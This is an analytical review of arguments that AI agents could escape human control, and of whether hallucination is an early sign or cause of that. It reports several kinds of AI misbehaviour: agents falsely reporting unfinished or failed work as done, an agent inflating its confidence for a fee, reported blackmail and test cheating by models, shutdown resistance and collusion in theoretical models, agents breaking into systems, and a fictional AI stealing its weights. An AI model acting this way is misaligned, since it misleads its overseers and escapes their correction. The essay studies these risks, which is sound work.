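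Thorstad accepts that training will leave some misalignment but doubts that it will be bad enough to matter. For example, an agent that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. He also thinks simple game-playing agents are a poor guide to language models, which understand a great deal about what people want. Stuart Russell has imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run trials. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, the same aim and asked if it would consider doing this. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

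His test shows that the model knows what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent would do after being rewarded in training for finishing tasks. Coding agents that report untested work as done could presumably also explain why nobody should do that. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about chatbots, arguing that their friendly talk reveals little because developers trained them until they produced it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The comparison works well for a chatbot doing what millions of people have already watched it do, but less well for an agent with powers it has never had.

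### Instrumental convergence

The usual reason for expecting an agent with an unintended aim to resist being switched off is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for many of the same means. Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 and 2014. The means Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π cannot do so once it is switched off, and it could calculate more digits with more computers.

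Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with any level of intelligence could have any final goal. If so, greater intelligence would not by itself make an agent's goals benign.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what it will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

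Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if chance had picked its desires. He gives every possible world a random value, with the same average for each world, symmetric around that average and independent of the others. Between any two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts a slight bias appears. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds W, where D(W) is how much the agent values W and P_A(W) is the probability of W if it does A. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the expected utility is

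σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²).

An act with one certain outcome has a spread of σ, while an act with four equally likely outcomes has a spread of σ/2. The act with the wider spread is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst, so the agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The lean is modest in Gallow's illustration with three acts, where the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

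He finds two further biases in sequences of decisions, one towards keeping one's desires and one towards choices that leave more options later. He finds none towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

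Gallow's result is only as relevant as its assumption that an agent's desires are picked at random, which he grants to Bostrom for the sake of argument. Developers instead train agents to finish tasks, and an agent switched off halfway through fails its task, whatever the task is. This seems a better reason to expect resistance to shutdown than any count of possible desires. But it applies only until the task is done, and it gives much less reason to expect an agent to gather resources without limit.

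### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. They used a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A policy is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

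Suppose, for example, that an agent can either enter a state called "off", which it can never leave, or keep running and settle in one of two other states. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal agent avoids shutdown. If there were 99 running states instead of two, and all 100 states had different rewards, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible assignments.

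The general results compare actions that lead to different sets of options. If one set contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled, then under certain conditions reward functions tend to favour the larger set. Here "tend to" means that for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations (ways of reassigning the same rewards to states) favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

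Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of such a number. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

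The theorem helps answer the objection that people who fear power-seeking are only projecting human drives onto machines, because in this model the tendency comes from the structure of the environment. But the results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents can observe only part of the environment in most real tasks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis to policies within a small margin of optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also concede that developers try to choose good rewards, so not all permutations of a reward function are equally likely.

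Thorstad objects to the counting of states itself. He replaces "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. Perhaps developers could then make dangerous agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, and the problem would be easy to solve. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, but then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which does seem better. The theorem's result depends on how a modeller divides the world into states, which is a serious weakness in a forecast about real agents.

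Another objection is that an agent might seek power only within limits. Thorstad points out that most people want money but few rob banks, because they also care about other things. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without obliterating every competitor. These are strong objections to the prediction that agents would disempower all of humanity, but weaker objections to a prediction of bounded loss of control, as Stix and colleagues use the term. An agent could disable its monitoring to finish a job, and do great damage as a result, without any interest in ruling anyone.

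### Authority and correction

People already let agents run commands on live systems, and Kraus notes that businesses are trying to build more autonomous agents because these might be useful and profitable. So the claim that people will give agents authority needs less defence than the claim that people could not take it back.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to resemble a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Such a system could think much faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent unforeseen strategies. They also argue that developers get only one try at controlling a system strong enough to kill everyone. Developers can learn from failures on weaker systems, but the methods that worked there may not work on the stronger one, where a single failure would be fatal.

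Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI system called Sable steals a copy of its own weights and uses biolabs to start a pandemic. Better security at either stage might have stopped it. Cheap language models could monitor a more capable system's outputs for signs of malice, and billions of other AI agents might also obstruct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might collude.

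Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems would pass through a middle stage, in which people could correct problems as they appeared, rather than cross a sharp line between a safe "before" and a fatal "after". They compare this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which might grow slowly and still wait until they were all mature before turning on their captors.

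The dragon story depends on the young dragons being able to keep a secret. An agent has to be quite capable before it can recognise that it is better off waiting and hide its aim from people who are looking for it. If capability grows gradually, some earlier agents would probably try this and do it badly, which would give people a warning. Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement matter here because a sudden jump in capability could remove that warning. The warning would also only help if people acted on it, perhaps by withdrawing a profitable product.

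### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any agent resisting them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this passive route in steps that need neither hidden aims nor a drive for power:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
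2. AI systems will increasingly do that work better or more cheaply. Companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose ground to those that don't.
3. As these systems come to need people less, they will drift away from what people want.
4. Drift in one makes the others harder to correct. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
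5. In the end, people can no longer command enough resources or influence to reverse the process.

The economy is their most developed example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. People can influence what the economy produces by spending money, and most of them have money because their work is useful. If AI systems did nearly all the work, people would lose the wages that give them this influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

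Delegating decisions to AI also makes it harder for people to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. The company in the previous section whose database staff had left would then struggle to hire replacements, because nobody had trained any. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

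People may live well on investments or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In what they call absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Gradual Disempowerment* fills a real gap because it describes a loss of control that perfectly obedient agents would not prevent. Even if each agent did exactly what its owner wanted, competition could still push every owner to delegate more. But the claim that this process becomes irreversible is harder to support than the claim that it begins. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause caused by a market crash or public backlash might give people time to rebuild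 skills and change laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that economic pressure would weaken such efforts, which is more convincing for a single company or country acting alone than for many acting together.

### Testing the argument

Barnett and colleagues object more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence, so it cannot fail any test run today. They add that the pair did not anticipate language models or how easily they could be made to act friendly, yet still maintain that their theory fits. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing models as evidence, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human behaviors, whereas the theory predicts alien motives.

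The complaint is fair to only some of the premises. The general claim that correct rewards can produce wrong aims did lead to predictions about simple systems. Researchers had suggested a game with keys and chests before Langosco and colleagues built it. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was always useful. The agent learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In the test, where there were twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

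The claim that correction would fail is much harder to test. A decisive test would need an agent able to defeat its overseers, and if correction failed, the test would itself cause a loss of control. The optimistic view is hard to test for the same reason. Barnett and colleagues observe that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and patched them. This evidence all comes from systems that people could still correct. It also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

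### Where experts stood in 2026

The interim edition of the Safety Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), said that researchers disagreed about how likely society was to lose control of general-purpose AI. It attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast capabilities would grow, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work.

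By 2026 the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus agreed about existing systems, but opinions about future ones still differed widely. In a paper dated June 2026, Thorstad rejected the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking, but acknowledged that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell had expressed significant concern about existential risk, and that many researchers had sympathized with such claims in surveys. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky had told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus considers such confidence premature, though he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

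Signatures and surveys of this kind show how worried people are, but they usually don't show which premises those people accept. A researcher could think the power-seeking theorem is irrelevant to real agents and still sign a statement about extinction because they are worried about gradual disempowerment.

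## The case that hallucination is an early loss of control

Of the five premises in the argument about future agents, the one that today's models can best help test is that training will not reliably determine an agent's goals. People who regard hallucination as an early loss of control usually start from this premise, but they often conflate two claims. One is that hallucination is a symptom of developers' inability to make a model behave as they want, even when they try hard. The other is that hallucination could itself cause a loss of control, because an agent with real authority and a false picture of its surroundings may do things nobody wanted, whatever its goals.

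Hallucinations might be a sign that training goes wrong in ways that will matter later, and they might cause a disaster themselves, but either claim could be true without the other. If hallucinations come only from ignorance, they are not evidence about an agent's aims, yet an ignorant agent could still shut down a power station. If people kept every unreliable agent away from anything important, hallucinations would cause no disaster, but they might still be a sign of a problem in training.

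### Hallucination as a symptom

Yudkowsky and Soares make the symptom argument in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, which calls hallucination both a limitation and a misalignment. In their example, a model has to draft a legal brief without knowing the precedents. A real lawyer's brief would cite real cases by name, volume number and year, and would never contain an apology for not knowing the case law. Training on text prediction reinforces resemblance to real text, and a brief with invented citations resembles a real one much more closely than an admission of ignorance does.

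Telling the model to admit ignorance may not help. On their account, the model then writes roughly as a lawyer who is willing to say "I don't know". But that imagined lawyer knows the cases and never needs to say it, so the model still invents citations.

Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers and users want a model to admit when it doesn't know something.
2. Pre-training reinforces text that resembles what a knowledgeable person would write, and an invented citation resembles it more than an admission does.
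3. Models therefore acquire a disposition to invent, which nobody wanted.
4. Instructions and later training have not removed this disposition, although a fix would be lucrative and many people are looking for one.
5. So developers cannot yet reliably choose a model's dispositions.
6. Gaps between what models do and what people want may look small now, but they would have huge consequences in much more capable systems.

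In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to what training reinforced. They leave open what mechanism resulted, and do not claim that the model has a motive to sound like a lawyer. This caution makes the first five steps easier to defend but weakens the link to the sixth. A drive to imitate lawyers might show up in new ways in a more capable system, whereas a habit of filling gaps with plausible text might fade as there are fewer gaps to fill.

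The fourth step is the most distinctive part of the argument because developers have every commercial reason to prevent hallucination, whereas with many other AI risks one can argue that they haven't seriously tried yet. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training after the text-prediction stage could fix hallucination in theory. But they wrote in mid-2025 that, in practice, training for user satisfaction had taught models to flatter people, and the models still hallucinated.

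Hallucination suggests that a model has the wrong aims more strongly than most software errors do, because of the form it takes. A model that merely lacked knowledge could produce gibberish or blanks, but models that hallucinate produce confident, well-formatted citations, as one would expect if training had reinforced the look of a good answer. The failure to eliminate hallucination is weaker evidence, since engineers fail to eliminate most kinds of error, including misheard words in speech recognition, which nobody attributes to wrong aims.

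*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, where Soares works, makes a similar argument about agents. It quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that current systems often "claim to have finished when they clearly haven't". The memo lists this under deception, but such a claim is also a false statement presented as fact. According to MIRI, developers patch individual problems by trial and error because nobody understands the models well enough to fix the cause.

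### Whether better behaviour counts against it

In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the podcast host raised the objection that newer models behave better, pointing to the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Soares replied that we would see the same progress whether developers were learning to make models care about the right things or models had strange drives that happened to overlap with the right things under training conditions. He compared this to early humans, who would have had more children as they got smarter whether or not they cared about reproduction as such. The difference became obvious only when people invented contraception.

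Soares therefore looks for cases where the two theories make different predictions, and these are mostly odd or extreme. He thinks hallucination is probably such a case and that "something like a drive" is the simplest explanation for it. But he adds that nobody can check this by looking inside the model.

*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, gives this reply in writing and adds that a model that knows better won't necessarily act better. ChatGPT could explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet it encouraged such delusions in long conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it may have lost access to this knowledge after hours of talk. They also warn against confidently assuming that lessons from language models will transfer to superintelligence, which applies equally to their own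 use of hallucination.

Soares is right that good behaviour in ordinary cases fits both theories. But he also expects developers to eliminate hallucination eventually, and according to the companion page, how easily they do so matters little to the argument. This is hard to reconcile with treating hallucination as evidence, because if its persistence supports the theory of strange drives, its disappearance must count against that theory.

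Suppose someone initially gives each of the two theories a 50% chance. They think hallucination had a 90% chance of persisting this long if models have strange drives and a 60% chance if they don't. They should then become 60% confident in strange drives if it persisted, and 20% confident if it disappeared. But if it disappeared, Soares could answer that the drive was still there, because he suspects that current methods only shove such problems "under the rug". He would then need a way to tell a hidden drive from one that training had removed.

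### Hallucination as a cause

The cause argument does not depend on a theory of drives. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings proposes banning generative AI from directing any weapon until people can model and predict its hallucinations. She imagines a drone whose vision software labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. The mistake may not matter on a reconnaissance flight, but on a bombing mission the same mistake could kill the people in the truck, though the drone has no hostile aim in either case.

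Much of Cummings's evidence about weak reasoning comes from GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed. But her condition for lifting the ban doesn't depend on that evidence, because it concerns whether people can predict the errors rather than how common they are. Rare errors may even be harder to guard against if people can't tell when they will occur.

Stix and colleagues extend the same reasoning to loss of control. They hold that some malfunction has to trigger any loss of control, and they divide malfunctions into misalignment and pure malfunctions. Their example of a pure malfunction is a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Users who asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to got an explanation of the word "distribute", because the string was so rare that the models had never learned to use it. In a footnote, they also count reliability failures as pure malfunctions, which would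 include hallucinations that come from ignorance.

A malfunction can cause a loss of control only in what they call a state of vulnerability, where an advanced AI system already has, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capability to cause that loss. They compare this state to a bomb that needs only a spark. An AI system might create it by acquiring access for itself, but people could also create it by giving agents ever wider permissions for the benefits this brings.

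Stix and colleagues conclude that in a state of vulnerability "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Even if alignment were solved, the system would have to work perfectly for as long as people used it, and nobody could prove beforehand that it would.

The conclusion depends on how likely each deployment is to trigger a loss of control. If that probability is q, the chance of at least one loss of control in n deployments is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, the chance over 1,000 deployments is about 63%. With q at one in a billion, it is about one in a million. Stix and colleagues do not estimate q. Some malfunction is close to certain, but this doesn't show that a malfunction large enough to cause a bounded or strict loss of control is at all likely.

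Long-running agents add a less obvious route, because they often have to compress their history to keep it manageable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that a compression method designed to keep task-relevant information won't necessarily keep a safety constraint that hasn't come up for a while. A developer might tell an agent at the start never to touch the customer records. Hundreds of steps later, that instruction could be gone from the agent's working text, and the agent might delete the records and report that it had followed every instruction.

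### When the controller's model is wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers in safety-critical industries use to analyse accidents, fits the cause argument well. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller keeps a process within safe limits by sending it commands and reading the feedback. It chooses commands using a process model, which represents how the process works and responds. If the model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even though every component is working as designed. A wrong model can also lead the controller to omit a needed command, send one at the wrong moment or continue one for too long.

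The database deletion involves two controllers. The agent controls the database, and its process model contains the false belief that the address belongs to the test copy. The developer controls the agent and relies on the agent's report for feedback. When the agent reports that it has cleared the test database, the developer's process model becomes wrong in the same way as the agent's. A single false belief therefore causes the accident and hides it from the person who could have limited the damage. Chin and colleagues' control loop fails at the same two points.

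*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* defines the process model for both human and AI controllers, but it analyses only cases where a person controls a system that contains an AI. Describing a hallucination as an agent's faulty process model is therefore an inference from the definition. The paper's own scenarios apply more directly to the developer. In one, people overestimate what an AI system can do and rely on it for work beyond its abilities. In another, feedback arrives late, wrong or not at all.

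The paper also draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's observation that control often degrades slowly before an accident, partly because people grow complacent when nothing seems to go wrong. Agents that report failed tasks as successes could make this worse, because managers may see a long run of good results and relax their checks just when they need them.

Asking the agent how confident it is may not help much. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents systematically overestimated their own chances of success. Asking them to look for bugs in the finished work tended to give the best-calibrated estimates, but some overconfidence remained.

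The experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026) was designed to rule out honest mistakes as the explanation for this kind of overconfidence. The researchers told a language-model agent its true probability of being right on each task and let it choose what confidence to report to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task. The agent gained a fee if the user delegated but risked its reputation if it then failed, and it still inflated its confidence. Where the theory predicted full inflation, a score of 1, the agent averaged 0.716. It held back mainly because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate.

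The agent had the correct number and a reason to exaggerate, so it misreported under an incentive rather than hallucinating from ignorance. A user who gets such a report is no better informed than one who gets an honest mistake, because both reports are overconfident.

### How small errors add up

An agent that works through many steps has many chances to go wrong. If each of N steps is correct with probability p, and all must be correct, the chance of success is pᴺ. With an error rate of 1% per step, the agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, it does so about 90% of the time.

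One can also ask how long a task can get before the chance of success falls to some level s. The answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% accuracy this rises to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that minor hallucinations can accumulate over many steps into unsafe outcomes.

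Both calculations assume that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If an agent with a 1% error rate catches half its errors before they do harm, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 61%. If it catches nine out of ten, the chance rises to about 90%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models runs in which an error contaminates the agent's work, and the agent may then recover or fail. Suppose that at each step after an error, the agent recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise continues with the error unresolved. The share of errors that end in failure is then b/(b + r). If b is 10%, raising r from 10% to 90% cuts that share from a half to a tenth. Long-run success in the paper's model depends mainly on r, but in 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents rarely caught their own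 errors and often failed to recover from the first one.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. In another experiment cited there, researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell even though they had supplied the knowledge and plans it needed. The agent in the database example might make ten more mistakes after the first, all because it was still treating the live database as the test copy.

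*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares such effects with the simple formula, using 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts 33% success on tasks about four times as long, but the model managed only 22.2%. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong hypothesis. Averaged over all ten models, however, success fell less than the formula predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, rather than to about 34%. It rose slightly, to 52.1%, on the longest tasks.

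*The Horizon Gap* therefore treats the formula as a useful baseline rather than a law. Long tasks tend to either go fine or derail badly, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. Suppose that 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total. If the errors fall independently, about 37 runs will be flawless. If ten runs contain ten errors each, the other 90 will be flawless, and an overseer who checks a few runs could then easily see only good ones.

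Long tasks don't have to go wrong in this way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that broke a task into the smallest possible steps, gave agents one step at a time and corrected errors along the way. This approach probably works best when somebody can tell whether each step is right. It would help less with the database, because connecting, deleting and confirming could all go smoothly even though the agent had connected to the wrong one.

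### The off-switch game

Compounding error explains why agents fail at long tasks, but a failed task is not a loss of control if people can step in. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game that helps explain how a mistaken agent might also become hard to correct.

A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

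Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. A human who knows the true value will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so letting the human decide is the robot's best option, worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6 on average.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain:

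| Robot's probability that the action is worth +10 | Expected value of acting at once | Expected value of waiting | Gain from waiting over the best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 6, since switching off is worth 0 |
| 99.9% | +9.97 | +9.99 | 0.02 |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never loses by waiting for the human to decide, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting. If it expects the human to stop a good action by mistake 5% of the time, waiting is worth +9.5 instead of +10, so it will act at once. A robot that is 99.9% certain would do the same if it had that expectation or faced a small penalty for interrupting someone.

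Not letting a person switch it off can be the right choice for a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain would make the same calculation as the car. They conclude that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". An underconfident one will be ineffective, because it knows too little about what the human wants and can't tell which action to propose. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot that is too certain of what people want, and knows they are irrational, likewise has less incentive to defer to them.

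Applying this to hallucination is an inference, since the game concerns uncertainty about what the human wants, whereas hallucination mostly concerns facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues come close to it in a footnote, noting that a robot lacking some key information might choose an action that the human knows to be disastrous. In the database example, deletion might be worth +10 if the address belongs to the test copy and −20 if it belongs to the live database. An agent that is certain it has the test copy expects +10 and gains nothing by asking, even though it wants exactly what the developer wants. An agent with the same wrong guess but only 60% confidence would ask, so on this account the danger comes more from false certainty than from error itself.

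The game assumes an agent built to maximise the human's utility, which few would claim of a language model. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the result can fail even for such agents, because a programmer's error in the reward function can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. He argued for systems that would obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part worked correctly. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalises the model so that an agent's willingness to ask comes from rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty. This seems closer to how developers train language models, and it means an agent could learn to ask before every deletion, however certain it was.

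In the game, bypassing the human is also a single move, whether the robot disables its off switch or acts without asking first. The agent that deletes the database has only failed to ask, and its mistaken belief gives it no reason to resist a developer who tells it to stop.

Some false beliefs would give an agent a reason to resist correction, though. The STPA paper includes a scenario in which an AI system shares its operators' objectives but refuses a command because it correctly recognises that complying would be unsafe. An agent that wrongly believed the company's backup was corrupt might also refuse an order to restore it, to protect the customer records. It would then be resisting correction because of a hallucination, without any misaligned aim. We can't tell from Yang and colleagues' collection of challenged claims how often an agent would resist like this, because the collection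 includes only cases in which the agent gave way.

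## The case that hallucination is a different problem

An agent that refuses to restore a backup because it wrongly believes the backup is corrupt is a special case. The agent that deletes the live database has simply made a mistake, and it would stop if the developer told it to. Some researchers who take loss of control very seriously treat mistakes like this as a separate problem, and so do some who doubt that loss of control will be catastrophic.

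### Researchers who fear a competent system

The first group fears a capable system that resists correction. This is why Uuk and colleagues assessed power-seeking systems and left out merely unpredictable ones. They expected power-seeking systems to have the most severe and irreversible consequences, and they considered a system that actively resists correction "qualitatively harder to recover from" than an unpredictable one.

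They therefore looked for evidence of eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task), self-preservation, situational awareness (such as a model's knowledge that it is being tested) and strategic deception. Hallucination is not on the list. Based on the evidence for these eight properties, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible".

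Their choice is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it doesn't show that hallucination is unrelated to the eight properties. In both goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, training produced something other than what developers wanted, and people who see hallucination as a symptom say the same about it. A model that learned to invent citations because raters scored them highly would arguably be reward hacking.

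*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), similarly distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. The plan places active loss of control under misalignment and doesn't cover mistakes.

### Researchers who see a reliability defect

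The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to the second group. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They are also among the authors of a study of agent reliability, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which counts hallucination as a form of unreliability. It borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields like aviation and nuclear power:

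| Dimension | What it measures | How the database agent could fall short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | It clears the test copy on Monday and the live database on Tuesday, after the same order |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives faults and changes of wording | It picks the right database when told to "clear" it and the wrong one when told to "wipe" it |
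| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its success | It is as sure of the wrong deletion as of the right ones |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | It deletes customer records when it should have deleted test data |

Reliability in this sense differs from ability. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. But an agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum, because users know what to expect.

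Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times and also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the general ones. Confidence estimates became noticeably better calibrated, and the newest models broke fewer rules. But agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so other agents might do better.

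On this view, hallucination needs the same kind of engineering as other dangerous technology. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require a minimum reliability score before letting an agent work on live systems, and a higher score if it will work without supervision. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to work unsupervised.

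Calling hallucination a defect doesn't make it harmless, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of agents are benign but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (probability of breaking a rule) × (average severity when it does),

where severity runs from 0.25 to 1. An agent that does something terrible in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. They report the two parts separately as well, and keep safety out of their overall score so that good averages don't hide rare disasters. They evidently don't think that a failure has to be deliberate to be very bad.

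### Error is not disobedience

An agent can't knowingly defy its developer if it doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a power grid and causes a power cut by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. Better knowledge would have prevented that failure. Schneier and Raghavan's *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) describes a different kind, in which an agent got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The agent completed its task in a way nobody wanted, and it had to understand the booking system to do so, so knowing more would only have made it more effective.

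If hallucinations are like the power cut, they are not evidence that training gives models the wrong aims. The argument therefore directly answers the symptom claim, and is probably the best of the four.

But Shah and colleagues' distinction would count some hallucinations as misalignment. Their example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers which its overseers accept, although it knows they are incorrect. Such an answer is also a false statement presented as fact. In a footnote, they extend "knowing" to include an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, and a model whose training rewarded confident guessing might have such a bias. The argument therefore works for hallucinations that come from ignorance, but not for those in which the model had good reason to doubt what it wrote. Anyone using it against the symptom claim has to show that most hallucinations come from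 ignorance.

The distinction does not by itself weaken the cause claim, since a power cut does the same harm whether or not the agent knew about the line. Shah and colleagues also argue that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce risk drastically, and that it should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. It has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit this is partly because they set a very high bar for "severe". For AI mistakes they also recommend more capable models, staged deployment, automatic checks on whether an action is safe, and keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes.

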